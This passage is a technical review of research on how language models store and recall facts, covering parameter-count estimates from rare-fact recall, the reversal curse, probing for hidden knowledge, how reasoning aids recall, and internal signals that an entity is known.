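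The critics also flagged 131 questions, about 9%, as ambiguous or wrong. Most of these asked about a researcher who shares a name with another published researcher. Most of the others asked about something that shares its name with at least two other Wikidata entries. The critics used simple rules to find shared names, which may have flagged some sound questions. The rules also missed other kinds of ambiguity. For example, one question asked when Oxford University was founded, but teaching existed there by 1096 and the university received its charter in 1248. With the flagged questions removed as well, the estimate was about 1.5 trillion. The critics didn't consider this the true size either, but they took the large change as evidence that the method was unreliable for closed models.

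The paper's author agreed in a public reply. He said AI agents had produced the paper and its code in about four days, without outside review. He recalculated the estimate for GPT-5.5 under ten combinations of scoring rules and calibration models and got results from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters.

The revised version no longer subtracts points for wrong answers, so scores can't be negative and a floor at zero makes no difference. Li also removed ambiguous questions and now reports how the estimates change under other scoring rules.

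| Source of estimate | Points for a wrong answer | Gain per tenfold increase in size | GPT-5.5 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | −1, with tier scores floored at zero | 14.7 points | 9.7 trillion | 3.2–28.7 trillion |
| Critics' correction | −1, without a floor | 28 points | 1.5 trillion | 0.3–8.3 trillion |
| Revised version | 0 | 15.9 points | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15 trillion |

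The three ranges overlap between 3.2 trillion and 8.3 trillion, but this doesn't make a number in the overlap more reliable, because all three are based on largely the same questions and answers. The ranges also depend on closed models deviating from the line no more than open ones do. If a company has unusually good training data, its model's true size could fall well outside them.

Independent methods might narrow the range. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how well models have memorized popular texts, using fragments of various lengths. One of its two methods determines which of two models is larger, and the other estimates a parameter count from the results. On open models, both gave reliable lower bounds. On closed models, they ranked each company's products in the expected order and suggested that some developers have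 greatly enlarged their models between generations while others have kept theirs within a fixed size.

### Better reasoning, same recall

Li also found that between 2023 and 2026, open models of equal size showed no clear improvement in recalling rare facts, while their reasoning scores rose sharply. The critics' tests did not overturn this result.

Li compared the results with the Densing Law, an observed trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.5 months. If this applied to rare facts, a new model should know as much as an older one twice its size after 3.5 months. Li tested this by fitting accuracy to both size and release date:

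A = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀ N + β₂ · months

Doubling a model's size adds β₁ · log₁₀ 2 to its accuracy. The law predicts a gain of that size every 3.5 months, or about 1.3 percentage points per month. The revised version, which covers 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, measured a gain of 0.13 points per month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). The first version, with 96 models, found a change of −0.10 points per month.

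The critics repeated the first version's analysis with controls for developer and model family, without the landmark models, and with and without the floor at zero. The monthly change was always within 0.4 points of zero. A slow improvement remains possible. At 0.13 points per month, the gain over the whole period of almost three years would be about the same as from doubling a model's size. Under the Densing Law, the gain would match a more than 600-fold increase in size.

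Li also collected the open models' scores, as published by their developers, on other tests: SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and GPQA Diamond (postgraduate-level science questions).

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size | Monthly change at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test | 93 | 91% | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | +0.03 points |
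| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +1.99 points |

Models of a given size thus gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond but almost nothing on the two tests of factual recall. Li's explanation is that a skill can be compressed but a list of unrelated facts cannot. A better method for solving physics problems helps with thousands of questions and may need no more parameters than a worse one. Some of the gain on GPQA Diamond may also come from developers training their models on similar questions. The result doesn't refute the Densing Law in general, because the law was never meant to describe the recall of rare facts.

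Training can still affect how much a model of a given size knows, as the gap between OLMo-2-1B and Pythia-1.4B on Natural Questions showed. But Pythia is older than any model in Li's sample, and by late 2023 developers may have been training on enough text that size had become the main constraint. This would fit Gu and colleagues' finding that models start to learn rarer facts only once they are large enough.

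### Why inactive parameters count

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so its accuracy could fit Li's line for either its active or its total parameter count. The Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters uses 17 billion per token. The revised line predicts an accuracy of 44% from the active count and 66% from the total count, and the model scored 65%.

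The same holds for most of the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the revised version. Total parameters explain 67% of the variation in their accuracy, and active parameters explain 41%. In the first version, which had 37 models, the figures were 79% and 51%. Smith and colleagues also found that these models followed the same trend as ordinary ones when they counted total parameters.

The total parameter count describes how much a model can store because different tokens use different experts. A question about an Italian sprinter may need only a few experts and a question about a Canadian hill may need others, but the facts in both sets add to what the model knows. The active count describes how much computation a single token requires.

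The gap between 67% and 41% probably exaggerates how much better total parameters predict accuracy than active parameters do. The critics pointed out that most of the models have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, and a quantity that varies so little can't explain much of the variation in accuracy. When they compared errors in predicted size instead, active parameters did only about 13% worse. Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiments are better evidence that storage depends mainly on total parameters.

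### Models that look smaller than they are

A model that declines to answer gets no credit for a fact it has stored, so refusals can make the estimate of its size far too low. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but when it answered directly, its overall score of 60% corresponded to 181 billion. It got 34% of tier 5 right and 2% wrong, so it declined most of the questions. When it reasoned before answering, it got 84% of tier 5 right and 12% wrong, and the estimate rose to 2.2 trillion. Refusals may not explain the whole difference, because reasoning can also help a model recall facts.

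Refusals are harder to tell from missing knowledge in closed models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% overall and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51%. On the revised line, these scores correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. On tier 5, the older model declined 15% of the questions and the newer one about 85%. The older model got 77% of the tier right and 8% wrong, so it wasn't merely guessing more. Li considers it plausible that the newer model also stores these facts but declines to state them. The scores can't prove this, because Anthropic may have changed the model's size or training data.

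Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. Other models look larger than they are. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score without reasoning corresponds to 1.5 trillion. By that measure, Flash would seem eight times as large as V4 Pro, although it is less than a fifth of the size.

Subtracting points for wrong answers favours models that refuse over models that guess, so it can change which of two models looks larger. Without a penalty, the revised version puts GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7, which refuses more often, at 538 billion. With a penalty of one point and a floor at zero, it puts both at 1.2 trillion.

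## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

DeepSeek V4 Pro answered far more of Li's tier 5 questions when it reasoned first than when it replied directly. Its parameters were the same both times, so failing to answer a question doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues designed a test to separate the facts a model has not stored from those it has stored but can't produce when asked.

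### Ten questions about each fact

The WikiProfile test covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions for each. Each fact links two entities. In the paper's example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester.

Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded the fact. In one, the model has to continue the article's text from the point where the club's name should appear, typically after about 100 words. In the other, the same passage is followed by a question about the club. Another four questions test recall without the passage. Two ask directly where Oasis first played, one worded like the article and one in everyday language. The other two are reverse questions, which give the club and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those four recall questions.

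Thirteen models answered each question eight times, both with and without reasoning first. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if the model passes at least one of the two passage tasks without reasoning, and known if it passes all four recall questions. This gives five possible profiles.

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 (27 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) |
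|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Encoded, known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Encoded, not known either way | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Not encoded, not known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Not encoded, known with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The leading models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall many of these, amounting to between a quarter and a third of all the facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, now limits how accurately the best models answer such questions.

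### One success against four

The definitions account for part of this gap, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of the two passage tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four recall questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each task or question, with or without the passage, and that the results were independent. It would count as encoding 99% of facts and knowing 66%. The test would then show a large recall problem even though the model recalled facts equally well with and without the passage.

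The effect is smaller in practice than in this example, because a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, but it is still considerable. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and all four recall questions for about 65%. If passing the direct questions were enough to count as knowing a fact, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 fails to recall would drop from 35% to 17%.

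Requiring a model to answer all four questions about a fact correctly also widens the gap between popular and rare facts. If the results were independent, pass rates of 96% and 89% on single questions would become 85% and 63% on all four, which is almost exactly Gemini 3 Pro's gap. The reason for the strict rule is that someone who knows a fact should be able to use it however the question is asked. But the resulting percentages don't show how often a model fails on an ordinary question.

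The passage may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject completions that were too easy, but its instructions included a debatable example of a hard one. In that example, the passage describes a stadium in Athens that was refurbished and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of an unnamed event, the first modern Olympics. A model might guess the event without having stored anything about the stadium. But the smallest Gemma model passed a passage task for only 14% of the facts, so most passages don't give the answer away to a weak model. Nobody has measured how many passages a strong model could complete by guessing.

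The 95–98% result is also limited to well-documented facts. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that they could test small models too. The opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article is also among the most widely copied texts about its subject. GPT-5.5 failed most of the questions in Li's hardest tier, and nothing suggests that it has stored most of those answers.

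### Tom Cruise's mother

Of the WikiProfile facts that the larger models did not know, 40–50% failed only on the reverse questions. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had shown in *The Reversal Curse* that this problem can be severe. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 paraphrases of each but always putting the description before the name. The largest version of GPT-3 then produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For other facts, which appeared only with the name first, the model never produced the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

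The researchers found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name the parents of famous actors 79% of the time, but it could name the actor when given a parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Models can easily reverse a statement that appears in their prompt, so the failure isn't one of logic.

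The associative memory described earlier suggests why. Its matrix returns "Barletta" when multiplied by the vector for Mennea's birthplace, but nothing makes it return "Mennea" when multiplied by a vector for Barletta. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified model is trained only on forward facts, the part of its matrix that would have to hold the reverse facts stays at zero.

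Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what happens inside models that learn to answer reverse questions. They hid parts of the training sentences and trained models to fill them in. On facts about invented celebrities, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on reverse questions from near zero to 45%. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86%. Accuracy was zero when training never hid the name that the reverse question asked for. Even when training worked, the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that the models stored the two separately. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that memorizing both directions of a fact took up about as much capacity as memorizing two different facts.

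Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall. GPT-5 correctly answered direct questions about 83% of its encoded facts and reverse questions about 74%. In multiple-choice form, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The team infers that models have stored the link in both directions. But a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk lists Oasis among the options, so the model can answer using only the forward link from Oasis to the club. The passage tasks also test only the forward direction. Some of what WikiProfile counts as recall failures may therefore occur because training never stored the reverse link.

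More training text helps with famous facts, which appear in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after trillions of tokens because, under Zipf's law, many facts appear only a few times and may never appear in the order that a later question needs. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, and this greatly improved performance on reverse questions.

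### Answers a model ranks first but doesn't give

A different kind of evidence comes from models' internal vectors. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. They take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

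K = (pairs with the correct answer ranked higher) / (all pairs)

The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability it gives an answer or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's internal vector for a question and an answer. The team trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, then applied it to other questions. If the probe ranks answers better than any output score does, the team calls the difference hidden knowledge.

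The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe had a higher K than the best output score for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

In one example, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. "Volvo" got about 1%, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 attempts. When asked to check the answers, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 98% chance of being right. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones.

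For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Sampling more answers therefore has limited use. Average accuracy rose from 21% to 24% when the team let the probe choose among the sampled answers, and to 32% when they also added the right answer to the list wherever it was missing.

A probe can also succeed for reasons other than stored facts. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models on judging whether given answers were valid. The difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" already ranked the answers well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models' main fault was a badly placed threshold between "yes" and "no", and moving it raised the smaller model's accuracy from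 50% to 81%. When models generated answers freely, a classifier using ten surface features of the answers matched or beat probes on new data.

The misplaced threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they compared rankings, which don't depend on a threshold, and their probe also outperformed the "True" score. Surface features are a more serious concern, because the right answers the team added came from a database while the wrong ones came from the model, so the two may have differed in form. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also found that probes chose the right option more often than the models did, with both choosing from the same options. But those probes learned from correct answers to the same kind of test, so they may have picked up some of its patterns.

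### The first token of the answer

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for stored facts without probes. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them complete it. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

The first token of an answer is also a clue, since someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after seeing a "P". The team therefore compared right and wrong first tokens that began the same kind of answer and to which the model had assigned about equal probability. They used questions for which the right token was not among the model's main candidates. In four models, the model was more confident in its continuation after the right token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected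 by chance. Some stored information about the answer must explain this difference, but the difference is modest, so part of the benefit of supplying the right first token probably comes from the clue.

The models could rarely use this information without help. In one test, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, tried 36 possible first characters and kept the continuation it was most confident in. This helped little, because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer than in the right one.

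### Why reasoning helps

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering helps models recall many facts they can't recall directly, even though recalling them requires no logical steps. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, compared with at most 20% of those that were not encoded. It helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones.

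With reasoning, the models also gave the right answer more consistently across the eight attempts, so reasoning didn't just produce a wider range of guesses. In Gemma models, which had no special training in reasoning, prompting for reasoning made answers less consistent. The contrast between encoded and other facts is weaker evidence, because encoded facts were already easier and the models had missed only one of the four questions about some of them.

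Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, identify two ways reasoning helps, one of which is extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% when the model answered directly to 26.2% with the filler. On simpler questions about entities, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. A single "Let me think." also helped, so some of the gain came from switching the model to its reasoning mode, but the longer filler helped more. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

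Related facts also help the model recall an answer. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it answered wrongly without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The team then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own list, without any statement of the answer, and it again answered correctly. Meaningless text of the same length didn't help. On both question sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with such lists of facts than with meaningless text.

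The facts a model lists in its reasoning can be wrong, which makes a wrong answer more likely. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of answers were correct when every fact the researchers could check in the reasoning was true, and 26% were correct when at least one was false. Harder questions account for some of this gap, but a smaller one remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

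Models don't automatically reason in the way that best helps recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its recall by a little over one point on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The same instruction didn't help with mathematics, where training had already taught such models to work in steps. They also found that rewarding correct answers in further training improved recall.

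### Storage limits and a moving boundary

These findings are consistent with a limit of about 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters are enough to store all of English Wikipedia, and the leading models are probably far larger. They could hold nearly all of WikiProfile's facts and still lack most of the long tail. Gemma 3 27B also has more than 7 billion parameters, yet it failed to encode 23% of WikiProfile's facts. It has to store much else, and some of the facts may have appeared too rarely in its training data.

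Storage and recall are also less separate than the five profiles suggest. Picking one city out of 200 takes 7.6 bits. If a passage narrows the choice to ten cities, 3.3 bits are enough. A model that has stored four bits about the city could complete the passage but not answer a question without that context. WikiProfile would count this as a failure of recall, although storing the fact more completely would fix it.

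The Gemma results are consistent with this. Calderon and colleagues emphasise that larger models mainly encode more facts, but larger models also recall more of the facts they encode. Without reasoning, the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters recalled 6% of its encoded facts, compared with 24% for the 4 billion model and 47% for the 27 billion model. Size therefore still matters for recall, even if reasoning is a cheaper way to improve it in an existing model.

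It is hard for a model to recognise its own gaps because what it can recall depends on the question and on whether it reasons first. With reasoning, GPT-5 could answer all four questions about another 21.5% of the facts. If it had abstained whenever direct recall failed, it would have withheld answers it could have reached by reasoning. Confidence therefore has to refer to a particular question, answered in a particular way, rather than to the fact itself. A model that replies "I don't know" when asked which band first played at the Boardwalk may be right that it can't answer, even if it can name the club when asked about Oasis.

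## Signals inside the model that an entity is known

A model processes the whole question before it starts its answer, and by then its internal vectors may contain information about whether the answer will be right. A developer could use this information to make the model abstain or run a search. Researchers look for it by training classifiers to predict from the vectors whether the answer will be right, and by changing the vectors to see whether the model abstains more or less often.

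### Predicting success from the question alone

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate the probability that they could answer a question, before proposing any answer (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an output at the last token of the question and trained it, along with the rest of the model, to predict these labels.

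A common measure of such predictions is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the 52-billion-parameter model's results after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four kinds of question.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds |
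|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ability learned from trivia partly carried over to other tasks, and more so in larger models. Calibration carried over less well, because the estimates closely matched the model's accuracy on trivia but were mostly too low on other tasks. A threshold chosen on trivia would therefore make the model decline many questions it could answer.

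The estimates also rose when a relevant document was added to the prompt. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model estimated its chance of answering at 18%. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although training had included no articles placed before questions.

To check whether a high estimate only meant that a question was easy for any model, the team compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with different pretraining data. On the 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's estimates averaged 46% and B's 41%. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, A's averaged 41% and B's 48%. The estimates therefore depend on the particular model, but only slightly. This was a hard test, because questions that only one of two similar models can answer are probably borderline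 for both.

### Directions for known and unknown names

A classifier can reveal information in a model's vectors, but not whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers need to isolate the relevant part of a vector and change it, and a sparse autoencoder helps them do this. It is a small separate network that rewrites a vector x as a weighted sum

x ≈ b + a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + a₃·d₃ + …

where b is constant, each d is a fixed direction and each weight a is zero or positive. There are many more directions than numbers in x, but training penalises every weight above zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Ideally, each direction then stands for one recognisable thing. Researchers work out what it stands for by collecting the texts that activate it. They can also add a multiple of d to the vector while the model runs, which they call steering.

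Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to Google's Gemma 2 models and to Llama 3.1. They asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched for directions that were active at the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse, in all four categories.

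The best directions were in the middle layers. One was active for Michael Jordan, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

The team then steered Google's 2-billion-parameter assistant version of Gemma 2 on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model abstain almost every time. When they instead edited its parameters so that no layer could write along this direction, it abstained much less often. Adding the "known" direction had only a slight effect overall, though in one example it made the model invent details about a non-existent player.

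The added vectors were about twice as long as the ones they modified, so steering shows that the direction can affect the model's behavior, but not how much it normally does. Removing the direction gives better evidence that the model relies on it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders had been trained on the model as it was before post-training, so post-training apparently used a signal that already existed.

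The same signal also affects recall, which depends on attention to the name. Ferrando and colleagues found that the model attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced attention even to known names.

### Michael Batkin and Andrej Karpathy

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when it was only predicting text, but as an assistant it replied that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name.

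Anthropic's longer account, on its research site Transformer Circuits Thread, traces how internal features, similar to a sparse autoencoder's directions, activate or suppress one another. The format of a user conversation activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question, so the model abstains by default. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. But if the name is Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model replies "Basketball".

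Strengthening the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model express uncertainty instead of naming a sport. But strengthening the "unknown name" features alone didn't make the model abstain about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

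The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar and the requested detail is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It abstained when asked the same question about Josh Batson, who is less well known. Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known" features, more weakly than in the question about Jordan but enough to suppress the default. The model then produced a plausible title from the field he is known for. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model abstained on the Karpathy question.

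This case study covers a single hallucination, so it can't show how many others arise the same way. But it does show that a signal that depends on the name can be a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact.

### Recognition comes before knowledge

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both recognition and accuracy in each of four versions of the Polish model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. A linear classifier that read the model's vectors before the answer began separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. It separated famous from obscure real names about as well, so it wasn't merely detecting odd-looking names.

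The models were much worse at saying who the famous athletes were. Each model described each athlete five times in one sentence.

| Parameters | Famous athletes with all five answers correct | With more lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Some answers failed strict grading only because a length limit cut them off. More typically, the model identified the person correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Recognition was nearly perfect even though the model could hardly describe anyone reliably.

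Models can also express familiarity in words, and their answers track how often entities appear in their training data. Mozafari and colleagues repeatedly asked OLMo models which of two entities was more popular and turned the replies into a ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the entities' exposure in the training text, slightly higher than the correlation for Wikipedia page views. Among the least mentioned entities, the ranking's correlation was only 0.31, still well above that for page views. When the model instead rated each entity from 0 to 1,000, the correlations were 0.75 overall and 0.24 among the least mentioned.

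A model can therefore provide a rough estimate of how much text about an entity it was trained on, though the estimate is least informative for obscure entities, where it would be most useful. It is also a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact about the entity, as Kandpal and colleagues had shown using document counts.

Even leading models are sometimes wrong about whether they recognise a name. In tests described in *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised nearly all the public figures they were asked about but also claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names.

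### How well probes work on new questions

Information about the particular question would be more useful than familiarity with the name. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for it with a very simple probe. They recorded a model's vector at the last token of each question, averaged the vectors separately for questions the model went on to answer rightly and wrongly, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

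w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question's score is the position of its vector along w. The team determined w from TriviaQA and applied it to other questions. For comparison, they trained a second predictor that received only the question's text, and asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. The table gives average AUROCs for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

| Questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
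|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text-only predictor, which did not use the model's vectors, did best, so much of a probe's success there could come from learning which questions are hard. On unfamiliar sets of factual questions, the probe usually had a clear advantage, which suggests that its direction contains information about the model as well as the question. The advantage was small for Olympic medals, and for one of the six models the text-only predictor did better. None of the methods worked well on GSM8K, where answers require several steps of calculation.

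The probe may still largely measure familiarity. For one Mistral model, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, which the model put ten years too late. As with Karpathy, the model lacked a detail about a famous person.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that when models spontaneously replied "I don't know", the questions were mostly at the low end of the probe's scale. This suggests the direction reflects something related to abstaining, but it doesn't show that the vectors' position along it causes the models to abstain.

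Probes can also read a model's vectors while it is writing. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined answers in which the model had not yet stated a conclusion after 48 tokens. A probe on the vectors achieved an AUROC of 0.76 in predicting whether the eventual conclusion would be correct, compared with 0.52 for surface features of the text. The estimate is imprecise because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. Other predictors based on the visible text sometimes did as well as the probe.

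### Asking again

A simpler approach needs no access to the vectors. If a model has stored a birthplace, it should give the same town each time, and if it is guessing, the towns should vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation. Software samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Five matching answers give H = 0. If three answers name Barletta, one names Bari and one names Naples, H is about 1.37 bits. Grouping by meaning matters because "Barletta" and "the town of Barletta" are different token sequences but the same answer, which is a problem for methods that use only the probabilities of the tokens.

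*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares these methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. BioASQ consists of biomedical questions. The figures are AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Better of two probes | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

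Repeated sampling did best on two of the three tests and matched token probabilities on the third, but it requires generating several answers per question. A probe needs only one pass through the model, and if it reads only the question, it can give a warning before the model writes anything.

The two methods also detect different things. In the Bielik models, semantic entropy over five answers was worse than the internal signals at separating famous athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.71–0.83. It did better at separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes, reaching up to 0.87. The probe's results on this task were inconsistent across models. Its best score was 0.93, which Brzezinka treats as suggestive because the test included only 42 famous athletes.

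Repeated sampling cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that every sample had the same meaning for 39% of hallucinated answers on a set of ambiguous questions and 99% on financial summaries, the lowest and highest shares among seven datasets. Semantic entropy is zero for these answers. On six of the seven datasets, token probabilities still tended to show more uncertainty for them than for correct answers, but the two groups overlapped considerably.

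Stated confidence did worst in the comparison with probes, although the six models tested date from 2024 or early 2025 and newer ones may do better. Results also depend on how the model is asked. Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether their own answers were true. Without examples, the models gave most answers a probability close to 50%. They did better after seeing examples of the task, and better still on short answers when they could compare the proposed answer with several others they had generated.

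### Errors that look like recall

Most of these methods fail on some errors because the model may have learned a strong association between a person and a place that is right for one question but wrong for another. For example, a model may associate Barack Obama with Chicago, where he lived and worked, and wrongly give it as his birthplace.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated such errors from ordinary guesses. They blocked attention from the person's name to the position where the model predicts the answer, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. An error counted as associated with the name if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. The table shows how well three signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

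| Signal | Other errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

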